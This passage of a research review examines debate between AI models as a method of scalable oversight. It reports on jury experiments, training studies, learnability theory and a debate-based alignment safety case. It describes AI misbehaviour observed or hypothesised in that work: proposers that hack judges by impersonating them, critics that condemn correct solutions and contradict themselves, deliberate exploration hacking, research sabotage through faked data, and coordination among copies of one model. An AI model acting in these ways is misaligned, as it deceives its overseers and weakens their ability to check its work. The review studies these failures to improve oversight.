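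Juries made of copies of one AI model did worse. Carro and colleagues used three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and told two to hold one belief and the third to hold the opposite. The majority held the true belief in half the juries, so a jury that always followed its majority would have been right half the time. Voting was right 53.8% of the time, and juries of seven weren't significantly better. A false belief given to most members of a jury is an extreme form of shared error, and adding jurors in the same proportions doesn't remove it.

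Jurors could discuss the case before voting, so that a juror who spots a trick can warn the others. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists whether discussion, pooled votes and weighting by confidence help among its open questions. Carro and colleagues found that discussion did not help people, whose accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. When three copies of Claude had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

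The copies tended to conform to the majority. In panels that didn't have to agree, 25.1% of jurors in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. Minority jurors with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that debate among AI judges can amplify their biases, including a bias toward the majority view.

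Diverse panels gave a better result. When Carro and colleagues drew seven jurors from five models, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Minority jurors with the wrong answer corrected it 27.8% of the time, and those with the right answer gave it up 11.1% of the time. These results fit the case for diverse juries, but the researchers also gave the jurors different personal characteristics, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Condorcet's theorem describes voting, which they didn't test in diverse panels.

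A reader with a jury's verdict should therefore ask how often its members make the same mistake. The reader could check this by comparing their errors on questions with known answers, though the overlap on those questions may not predict how they would respond to a new trick.

### Errors that a debater can choose

Measuring jurors' average accuracy, even carefully, can miss the errors that matter most. Suppose each juror is right 65% of the time on 90% of questions, but a shared bias makes each right only 15% of the time on the other 10%. Their average accuracy is 60%, and a jury of 101 would be right on about 90% of all questions.

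Suppose a dishonest debater can turn any debate into one about the tenth kind of question. A single juror is then right 15% of the time, a jury of three is right 6% of the time, and the jury of 101, which did best in ordinary tests, is almost never right.

A formal account therefore needs a bound on error that holds whatever arguments the debaters choose. If the judge is wrong at most a fraction δ of the time, whichever answer is correct and however the debaters argue, then

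likelihood ratio of a verdict ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

A bound of 20%, for example, guarantees a ratio of at least 4. None of the three human studies provides such a bound. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters defended fixed statements, so the results concern average cases. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that worst-case robustness is crucial. Liu and colleagues tested deliberate manipulation, but only in forms they selected.

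UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests a weaker assumption that might still support a theorem. Let μ be a probability distribution over the small questions that people may have to answer. The assumption is that

probability that the human answer is wrong, for a question drawn from μ ≤ ε

To make a debate safe despite wrong human answers, without anyone having to know which ones are wrong, the proposal gives extra power to Bob, who attacks Alice's claim. Bob chooses a rule that marks up to a fraction ε of questions as unreliable, and if the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the human answer with any answer he likes. If both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up against any such set of errors.

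Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so UK AISI proposes a form of cross-examination in which a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, decides whether to reject each question. Sampling questions from μ then shows whether Cliff rejects too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, and it is unclear what the guarantee would be when the debaters have limited computing power.

Choosing μ is a bigger difficulty. It could describe the questions that people normally answer, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. If people are right about 99% of a million ordinary questions, they are still wrong about 10,000, and a debater who always steers towards those will fool them every time. Alternatively, μ could describe the questions that trained debaters reach. Researchers can observe these, but they would have to measure the error rate again whenever further training changed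 how the debaters argue.

The rule may also give Bob too much power. A commenter on UK AISI's post pointed out that the questions relevant to any one claim could be a tiny fraction of all questions. For example, all the questions people might be asked about caffeine and learning could fit within an ε of 1%. Bob could then overrule every human answer Alice needs, and she would lose even though her claim is true.

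*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* allows a small number of mistakes in low-stakes settings where developers can keep correcting the system through training. This limit is less suitable for someone who relies on one transcript for an important decision, because they have no later rounds in which to correct a mistake.

People also have no obvious way to measure ε without an answer key. A commenter on the post suggests comparing ordinary answers with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time, if researchers know μ. The commenter also suggests raising ε until debate stops making progress on the tasks people want done, then lowering it slightly. That would give the most protection that allows useful work, but the resulting ε could still be smaller than the share of questions people get wrong.

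## Checking that training leads to honest debate

Even a faultless judge can't ensure that two debaters argue well. The theorems describe an equilibrium, but the AI models that write a transcript use whatever strategies they learned in training. Similarly, knowing that perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw doesn't help predict the result of a game between two beginners.

Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to learn by self-play, in which copies of a model compete with one another. Training changes the model in small steps that make rewarded outputs more likely. It may stop before the debaters reach an equilibrium, or keep cycling through the same strategies. It may also end at a strategy that no small change improves, although a very different one would win more often. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore requires a developer to defend separately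 the claim that training has ended near an equilibrium.

### What untrained debaters can show

Most of the AI debaters described so far were existing models prompted to debate but not trained to win. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, point out that such simple tests show only how the models behave at the start of training.

Suppose a critic would use a certain misleading objection in one debate out of a million. A test with 1,000 prompted debates will almost certainly miss it. But during training, rewards can gradually make similar objections more common, until the critic uses this one all the time. Training may therefore erase good results seen with prompted debaters, or improve poor ones.

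Early training experiments used the QuALITY reading questions and assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) found no significant gain in judge accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found a significant gain using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one marked as better than the other. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but better consultants didn't have this effect.

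Because the researchers chose which answer each debater defended, these experiments could show whether training produces better advocates, but not whether a debater who is free to choose an answer learns to choose the right one.

### Mathematics with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems and let it choose which answer to give. The model played two roles. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob criticised it. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge stayed the same throughout training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. Alice solved slightly fewer at first, but soon solved more than the judge.

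The researchers compared this with training Alice without a critic, and with rewarding her directly from the answer key, which they used as an approximate ceiling:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy levels off |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

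Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting mistakes in how developers calculate it. Alice learned to write comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. She also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

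Kenton and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

When the coefficient falls, a judge's approvals can lose more of their value as evidence than the drop in accuracy suggests. For example, if 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves 70 of the correct solutions and 8 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 87% and a coefficient of 0.64. If reward hacking leads the judge to approve 74 of the correct solutions and 23 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 76%, but the coefficient falls to 0.17. The likelihood ratio of an approval falls from 2.9 to 1.07, so an approval is then almost no evidence that a solution is correct.

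The critic raised peak accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on the answer key's. It was more useful that accuracy didn't fall after the peak, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers pooled four debate runs with different settings and three runs without a critic, and they had only one run with the answer key. They report a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, so part of the difference may come from gentler training instead of the critic.

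### What the critic learned

Bob learned to hack the judge too. In early experiments with no word limit, his critiques grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default without some restriction like this. But a short limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

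Even with the limit, Bob put claims in bold or capitals and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic mistake. In his more substantive critiques, he pointed out steps that she had skipped. In others, he complained about the wording of the problem, for instance that it didn't specify whether the numbers were real or complex.

Early in training, Bob, the critic, often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because he received more reward when the judge rejected them. He ended up behaving the same under both sets of instructions, so a reader can't tell from the instructions alone how much evidence an objection provides. Suppose an untrained critic objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of correct ones, giving an objection a likelihood ratio of 4 against the solution. If training raises these figures to 98% and 95%,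 the ratio falls to 1.03, and the reader has to rely on the objection's content.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained only Bob and based his rewards on the answer key. He learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well, but when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Bob's ability to recognise mistakes therefore wasn't the main obstacle to better critiques. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for Bob to learn from, or too hard to persuade.

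Adding a rebuttal from Alice made no difference with the standard judge, which fits the earlier results with untrained debaters. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a rebuttal, this judge often accepted Bob's invented quotations and false claims that Alice had misread the problem. With one, it checked the mathematics more closely, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched the standard result. The rebuttals were full of capitals and accusations, which made the debates less pleasant to read.

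Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, and once wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training soon overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy was similar to that in the normal runs. This is encouraging, but an instruction is easier to override than a dishonest habit that a model has already learned.

### A critic that condemned everything

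Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result. They trained Qwen3-30B on harder questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer of their two protocols, the proposer gave a solution, the critic replied, the proposer answered, and the critic gave the final reply.

The proposer's accuracy rose during training. With the weaker judge, it ended up between the accuracy from consultancy and the accuracy from training on answer-key rewards, as the researchers had hoped. But after the first 50 steps, the judge's verdicts got much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it said in its first reply that the solution seemed correct, then called it incorrect in its final statement, when the proposer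 could no longer respond. With a stronger judge, the same pattern appeared later in training.

It may seem odd that a proposer can improve while the judge gets worse. The training method compares eight attempts at the same question and reinforces those that earned more than average, so what matters is whether correct solutions do better than wrong ones. Here are some made-up figures:

| | Before training | After training |
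|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts a correct solution | 90% | 10% |
| Judge accepts a wrong solution | 40% | 2% |
| Proposer's advantage from being correct | 50 points | 8 points |
| Judge's accuracy if 75% of solutions are correct | 82.5% | 32% |

After training, the judge is wrong about most solutions. The proposer still does better by being correct, but the incentive is weaker.

The researchers ran each protocol only once and say they put more work into the debate prompts than the consultancy prompts, so they can't yet claim that debate training is better than consultancy. The finding about the critic's behaviour seems more reliable, since the behaviour appeared with both judges and the researchers could see it in the transcripts.

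Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to task difficulty. They say that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the MATH problems, so it had little left to learn, and that Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (over 500 words). Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

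I think the limit on critique length probably matters at least as much. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic came to dominate when it had no length limit, and the Qwen critic could write several times the longest limit they set. The judges also differed, and Llama 3.1 8B may have been easier to sway. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. But in both studies, a critic allowed to write enough learned to exploit the judge.

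### Does the critic need training?

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* (2026) used a cheaper substitute. For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one. They then calculated what would happen if each side made several random attempts and submitted the one that the judge scored highest for that side. If a solution has rank r out of N, with the highest-scoring solution ranked N, the chance of submitting it after n attempts is

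(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With ten attempts, the proposer submits the highest-scoring of the 50 solutions about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single attempt.

On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic made the judge more likely to approve the solutions but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles, but reduced it on formal proofs. The researchers also compared debate with giving the proposer extra thinking time, matched to the length of a full debate. Debate did better on programming problems and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

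Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference to the proposer's accuracy, which suggests that an untrained critic may be enough. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, since thousands of training steps might be enough to find ways round a fixed critic even if ten attempts at a solution are not. Arcadia Alignment tested only 28 questions in its main analysis, and its method can't show whether a model learns a trick on one question and uses it on others.

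In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol meant to prevent obfuscated arguments. The estimator's probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the prover's average reward stayed around or below zero. They conclude that gradient-based training may not find the equilibrium the theory describes.

This is weak evidence against the protocol, because the behaviour of a prover that barely learned anything can't show where successful training would lead. The main models had only a billion parameters, and the larger ones did little better. The prover updated only once every five iterations, so it had 20 updates in 100 iterations, and its behaviour hardly changed. It often broke claims into subclaims that had little to do with them.

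### Strategies that training never tries

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies whether debaters can learn the right answers from verdicts alone. In each round, the debaters receive a question, the Proposer answers it, the Responder argues against that answer and the judge gives a verdict. Nobody tells the debaters the correct answer. They know what kinds of judge are possible, but not which one they have. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

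In one example, the same yes-or-no question comes up every round, and the Proposer can make one of two arguments. The judge answers correctly after the decisive argument whatever the Responder says, but after the weak one the verdict depends on the Responder's reply. The Proposer starts with a random answer and argument and changes them only after losing.

Suppose the Responder always makes the reply that confirms the Proposer's answer. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which happens a quarter of the time, it wins every round and never changes. If the Responder always made the opposite reply, the Proposer would keep changing until it found the right answer, after 1.5 losses on average.

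The unhelpful Responder counts as optimal if the only measure is how many debates it loses in the worst case. In the worst case, the Proposer always uses the decisive argument for the right answer, so every Responder loses every debate. Lechner and colleagues suggest using regret instead, which for the Responder means losses minus the debates that no reply could have won. They prove that

Proposer's wrong answers ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret

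Low regret on both sides would therefore guarantee few wrong answers. But developers would need to know which debates the Responder couldn't have won, and they usually don't.

The stuck Proposer is an example of exploration failure, in which training misses a better strategy because the model tries it too rarely or not at all. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic trained on 51,200 debates (100 steps of 512). A counterargument that the critic would use once in a million debates had only about a 5% chance of appearing during that training, unless training first made similar arguments more common.

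A model could also avoid a strategy deliberately. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls this exploration hacking and gives the example of debaters who don't use certain good counterarguments because they don't want people to know about them. It proposes an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the models aren't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. One idea is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward doesn't fall much, she probably wasn't avoiding better strategies. Another is to use the best of many attempts by a trusted model to estimate what the trained model should be able to find. Nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

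Kenton and colleagues checked whether their debaters had converged by matching versions of Alice and Bob from slightly different points in training, to see whether later versions beat earlier opponents more often. Alice seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training steps and Bob after about 25%, and there was no clear cycling. These results are compatible with an equilibrium, but the stuck Proposer and its unhelpful Responder would look just as stable.

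### Competing, cooperating and learning from a fallible judge

Opposing debaters may not make the best use of a judge even if both have low regret. Lechner and colleagues describe one special question for which every verdict reveals the correct answer. For the other questions, the Proposer can know the answer but not which argument will win, so it may lose half its debates whatever it does.

A Proposer that guesses on the special question forever still counts as optimal, because its worst result is no worse than losing half of the other debates. If the special question comes up in every debate, the Proposer will be wrong half the time. Cooperative debaters, who share the goal of being right, make at most one mistake because they learn from the first verdict.

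This shows that competition can permit a foolish strategy without forcing one. A Proposer that learned from the first verdict would also count as optimal. Cooperation also assumes that both debaters want to find the right answer, something people hope debate training will achieve.

The theory's results about wrong verdicts are more worrying. Suppose there is one yes-or-no question and 80 possible arguments. Exactly one of the arguments will convince the judge if the answer is yes, and none will if it is no. Each debate can test two arguments, so the debaters can find the answer in 40 debates. If they alternate between yes and no while they search, they make 20 mistakes.

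Now suppose the judge fails to recognise the decisive argument the first ten times it appears. The debaters can't rule out an argument after one failure, so they may have to go through all 80 repeatedly. The proof's lower bound implies that, if yes and no are equally likely, they will make about 200 mistakes on average in the first 800 debates, whatever learning method they use. About 25% of the Proposer's answers are then wrong, even though at most 1.25% of the verdicts are.

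In general, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the best fixed learning strategy would make with a perfect judge. Lechner and colleagues also give cooperative debaters a randomised method that makes at most 16 × k × d mistakes on average. Learners who see the supposedly correct answer after each round do much better, because their error rate can approach the rate at which those answers are wrong.

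The example is contrived, and the judge's wrong verdicts come exactly when they do the most harm. Random mistakes would usually matter less. But the result is relevant to systematic errors, because a judge who has trouble understanding one kind of argument would make mistakes just when that argument came up.

### What training does to a transcript's value

Training can make a transcript more useful by helping a critic find real mistakes and a proposer explain a solution clearly. It can also teach both what impresses the judge. A likelihood ratio measured with untrained debaters may therefore be too high or too low for trained ones.

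The made-up figures for the critic that condemned everything show how much this can matter. Before training, the judge rejects 60% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 6 against the solution. After training, the judge rejects 98% of wrong solutions and 90% of correct ones, so the ratio is only 1.09. If 75% of the trained model's solutions are correct, a reader who sees a rejection should still be 73% confident in the solution. If she used the old ratio, her confidence would fall to 33%, and she would reject a solution that is probably correct.

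In the same example, an acceptance becomes stronger evidence. Its ratio rises from 2.25 to 5 because hardly any wrong solutions get past the critic. If Alice had learned to hack the judge instead, an acceptance would be weaker evidence. A reader therefore needs figures measured with the trained debaters.

Training can improve answers without making the debate more informative. If it raises the share of correct solutions from 65% to 75%, the reader should be more confident in a new solution before she reads any critique of it, but the critique may tell her less than it used to. Kenton and colleagues say that they would keep only Alice's first response after training, and they consider it acceptable for Bob to lie during training as long as this improves Alice's solutions. To use the transcript as evidence, a reader needs a critic that helps her tell right solutions from wrong ones, and their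 training didn't directly reward Bob for doing that.

Tricks that work on the judge may also spread to new questions more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues found a much smaller gap between rewards on training and new problems when the rewards came from the judge rather than the answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. Researchers can detect such tricks by testing on new questions with an answer key, but not by looking at the judge's confidence.

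## Applying the result to questions with no answer key

Testing trained debaters on new questions can expose their tricks, but only if somebody already knows the answers. People mostly want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody knows, such as whether a research plan will work or whether an AI system's findings are sound. A reader can't measure debate's success rate on those questions, so she has to infer it from results on questions that researchers could score.

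### From a success rate to a justified belief

Reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Alvin Goldman put forward in 1979, makes this inference look simple. It says that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually leads to true beliefs. Looking at a cat in good light is reliable, so a person can be justified in believing that there is a cat in front of her without knowing how eyes work. In the same way, if believing the winners of debates usually leads to true beliefs, a reader could be justified in believing a winner without following any of the theorems.

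Goldman set a slightly different standard for reasoning because it starts from other beliefs. Adding up a bill correctly still gives the wrong total if the prices are wrong, so he required only that reasoning usually lead from true beliefs to true conclusions. A reader who updates on a verdict also starts from other beliefs, such as the belief that both debaters were trying to win. If that belief is false, she can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion.

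In Goldman's theory, justification depends on how reliable the process actually is, whether or not the person using it knows. But someone deciding whether to rely on a transcript has to estimate that reliability, so she needs to know which type of process she is using. This is difficult because every debate belongs to many types of process at once, and their success rates can differ widely. Goldman noticed this difficulty, and Richard Feldman and Earl Conee later developed it into an objection called the generality problem.

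### One debate, two success rates

Suppose two AI systems debate why a government cancelled a supersonic airliner in the 1970s. Both have read a long archive file that the reader hasn't seen, and software checks their quotations. Before the debate, the reader has a general belief about supersonic flight that may be false, and she thinks the answer that eventually wins has a 30% chance of being right.

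One accurate description of this debate is "a debate about a hidden document, with checked quotations". Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments were right in 88% of such debates, which gives a likelihood ratio of 7.3 and raises her credence to 76%, so she should accept the answer. Another accurate description is "a debate about the history of a technology, read by someone who already has a belief about it". Judges in Carro and colleagues' basic experiment were right 57.6% of the time, which gives a ratio of about 1.4 and raises her credence only to 37%, so under this description she should reject the answer.

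Making the description more specific doesn't solve the problem. "Debates about this file, read by this person on this day" covers a single case, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%, and she doesn't know which. A very broad description, such as "debates between AI systems", averages over cases that have little in common.

The sensible compromise is to describe a debate by the features that change how often judges are wrong. Experiments have identified several, including whether the judge can see the source, whether the critic is better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and how the debaters were trained. But researchers found these features by scoring verdicts against known answers, so nobody knows whether a feature matters if it never varied in their tests.

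The lack of an answer key is one such feature, and it probably matters. A question often has no key because experts can't settle it, which may also make mistakes harder for the critic to find and for the judge to recognise. Suppose a test contains 80 questions that experts can settle in an hour and 20 that take them a week, and judges are right on 90% of the easier questions but only 60% of the harder ones. Their overall accuracy is 84%, a ratio of 5.25. For a question that experts have failed to settle in a year, the 60% figure is a better guide. It gives a ratio of 1.5, which may still be too high.

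Rerunning debates with the speaking order reversed can reveal some of the judges' errors without an answer key. If exactly one of the two answers is right, a judge whose verdict changes was wrong in one of the two runs. So if 40% of the verdicts change, judges are wrong at least 20% of the time across both runs. The true error rate may be higher, because a judge can be wrong both times.

Some questions get an answer key later. Researchers could hold a debate about whether a drug works before the trial results come out, then score the verdict against them. This would be a fairer test than using questions whose answers people already know, but it leaves out questions that never get settled.

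### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives the fullest account so far of what must be true for debate to work without an answer key. A safety case sets out the evidence and reasoning for believing that a system will be safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues call theirs a sketch because its details are hypothetical and much of the evidence depends on future research.

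In a hypothetical example, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system to do AI research. One copy of the system gives advice but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper that would have taken people one to two weeks. They then reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking data.

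The company would train the system through debate and keep training it during use. Since nobody could check all its answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that works out every possible argument and counterargument. A model that simulates human judges would then assess each line of argument. They hypothesise that this procedure would give mostly true answers. If so, debate would only have to reach the same answers with much less computation.

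The comparison makes the problem more precise, but the imaginary procedure would take far too many resources to run, so nobody could score its answers either. Confidence in the procedure has to come from arguments about its structure and evidence about human judgement.

The sketch has four main claims: training has taught the system to play the debate game well, the game rewards correct answers, the system stays similarly accurate during use, and its remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm. Human judgement could fail even if the rules of the game are sound, so it is clearer to count it separately:

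| Premise | Evidence that Buhl and colleagues propose | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploration:** training has found the best strategies, and the models haven't avoided any on purpose | Further training brings little improvement, and tests find no rewarding strategies left untried | A reliable way to carry out those tests |
| **The game:** good play leads to correct answers | A proof that debate closely matches the imaginary procedure | Support for the assumption that small errors don't change the result |
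| **Human input:** the judgements are accurate enough | Trial debates and comparisons with known answers | A standard for how much systematic error is acceptable |
| **Continued training:** accuracy doesn't drift during use | Debates about new answers, followed by retraining | Evidence that updates happen often enough |
| **Low stakes:** a few errors can't do serious harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Protection against subtle sabotage over a long period |

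Buhl and colleagues leave the box for evidence blank in two places. One is for stability, the assumption about small errors. The other is for their view that deliberately avoiding strategies is the main way training can go wrong, which they describe as mostly a hunch. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

They also define honesty as giving correct answers, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Holland and colleagues have shown that debaters can be honest in this sense and still pursue other aims.

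### Five premises at 90%

Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of the five premises and thinks they are independent. The chance that all of them are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Together, five premises that each look fairly safe give only 59% confidence in the conclusion. To reach 90%, the developer would need about 98% confidence in each premise.

The premises may not be independent. If a more capable system is better both at avoiding strategies in training and at fooling judges, the premises would tend to fail together, and the chance that all five are true could be as high as 90%. If the failures never overlapped, that chance could be as low as 50%.

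The system might be safe even if a premise is false, because it may not try to sabotage anything, so a figure of 59% doesn't imply a 41% chance of disaster. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining debate with other arguments, such as tests of the system's behaviour or evidence from its internal workings. If two independent arguments each had a 59% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be about 83%. But the arguments would have to fail for different reasons, and a system that can deceive judges may also be able to deceive testers.

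The same calculation applies to someone reading a transcript. She may have good evidence for each step between the test results and her own question but too little for the whole chain, especially if each piece of evidence comes from a different kind of debate.

### Why low stakes matter

The sketch covers only low-stakes settings, in which a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let L be the most damage one decision can do and k the number of decisions between rounds of retraining. The setting is low-stakes if L × k is small compared with everything the developer has at stake. For example, if a bad decision loses at most $1,000 and the developer retrains after every 50 decisions, it can lose at most $50,000 between rounds. This is low-stakes for a $100 million project but not for a $100,000 one.

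Over T decisions, the total loss compared with a perfectly aligned system grows no faster than

L × k × √T + L × ε′ × T

where ε′ is the share of wrong answers that debate training fails to remove. Suppose L is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 5%, and ignore the constant factor that this kind of formula leaves out. Over 10,000 decisions, the first term comes to 1,000 and the second to 500. Over a million decisions, they come to 10,000 and 50,000. The average cost of adapting to new situations falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per decision, but the average cost of the remaining errors stays at 0.05 however long training continues.

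Continued training therefore can't remove mistakes that the judge never notices. An answer key would reveal these mistakes, but the questions the system is supposed to answer don't have one, so ε′ is the hardest number to estimate for them.

An average error rate can also hide a concentration of errors. Suppose the research system takes 100 actions in each of 100 runs, and 1% of its 10,000 actions are bad. There could be one bad action in each run, or all 100 could fall in a single run, so that every action in that run is sabotage. Buhl and colleagues reset the datacentre to make coordination across runs harder, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. A system might not need to coordinate if it behaved badly only on one particular kind of question.

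The proposal includes an additional check for important outputs. The developer would train another version of the model to assess the finished paper, hold several debates about it, and use the paper only if it passed all of them. This would help with random errors, but a false claim that exploits a consistent weakness in the judge could pass every time.

### Ways for the argument to fail

A safety case lists its defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine its evidence. Three of the defeaters Buhl and colleagues list are especially relevant to questions without an answer key.

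Some truths may be knowable only through heuristics, which are rules of thumb learned from many examples. An experienced researcher may have a good sense of which experiments will fail without being able to say why. A debater with the same ability would struggle against an opponent who asked for reasons, so it could lose while defending the right answer. Buhl and colleagues think this is particularly plausible in AI research, where people often can't defend their taste in projects with a step-by-step argument.

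The debater could instead cite a track record, for example that its hunches about experiments were right in 80 of the last 100 cases. That would be evidence only if the new experiment is like those 100, which raises the generality problem again.

Buhl and colleagues worry more about false claims that seem to have good arguments. A debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Suppose it argues that a method is robust, that robust methods don't fail in use, and that this method therefore won't fail in use. One judge sees only the first claim, takes "robust" to mean that small changes in wording don't alter the model's answers, and approves it. Another judge sees only the second claim, takes "robust" to mean able to withstand anything users might do, and also approves it. Both judges are right about the claim as they read it, but the conclusion doesn't follow.

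The trick works because judges see only the small questions at the ends of the argument's branches. Cross-examination can catch it, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which doesn't penalise this kind of inconsistency. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol will combine the two methods.

The remaining defeater is that human judges may be less accurate in fields where developers can't measure their accuracy. Developers could measure how often people are right about mathematics by comparing their judgements with proofs, but people who can recognise an invalid step in a proof may still be poor judges of whether an experiment is worth running. Where nobody can check the answers, developers could look for known biases, but they would miss any that nobody has discovered.

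The simulated judges add another source of error. If people answer 95% of the small questions correctly and the simulation agrees with people 95% of the time, the simulation could be right as little as 90% of the time. A simulation that is a capable AI system might also deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps to help the system in training. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the argument to secure.

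### Philosophical questions

One objection in the comments on the safety case is that human philosophy is easily led astray and path-dependent, meaning that the conclusion people reach depends on the order in which they meet the arguments. For example, someone might first accept that adding happy people always makes the world better, and conclude from this that an enormous population with barely worthwhile lives is better than a small and very happy one. Someone who started by rejecting that conclusion could use the same reasoning to give up the principle, and both would have responded consistently to a valid argument.

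This is a deeper problem than ordinary judge error. The safety case treats the imaginary procedure as a standard that debate should match, but if people's answers depend on the order in which they consider the arguments, working through every argument may not produce a single answer. Careful people could reach different conclusions even with more time and patience, and a debater who controlled the order could choose between those conclusions.

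Buhl and colleagues' best reply is that they have limited the range of questions. Their system would answer conceptual and empirical questions about AI research, such as how a program should store its data. They exclude questions that involve value judgements, such as those in population ethics. They chose this field partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias there.

The restriction answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because it still allows conceptual questions. Some of those in alignment research, such as what counts as deceiving a user, are close to philosophy. The restriction also means that a successful safety case for AI research would give a reader little reason to trust a debate about ethics. She could test for path dependence by having separate groups read the same arguments in different orders. If the groups disagreed, she would know that the order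 of the arguments had affected the verdict.

### An early test on sabotaged research

Researchers can test the threat in the safety case by planting sabotage in research and seeing whether judges notice. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attempt to do this with a collection of AI safety research codebases, some genuine and some subtly sabotaged. Earlier work on the same collection had found that people were poor at telling the genuine codebases from the sabotaged ones.

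Debate gave little or no benefit over a single AI judge. The researchers had more success when they divided the work among many AI agents, each looking for one kind of sabotage. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random sabotaged project as more suspicious than a random genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. The divided search scored about 0.09 higher than the single judge, but the difference was within the range of chance.

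This work is preliminary, and a different protocol or better debaters might do better. It still shows that a result may not carry over to another debate that fits the same description. A debate about sabotaged research is also a debate about code, and the larger Qwen pairing gained from debate on programming problems, so a reader relying on that result would have expected a benefit here too. One possible reason for the difference is that a program is wrong if it fails a test, whereas sabotaged research code can run perfectly and give a misleading result.

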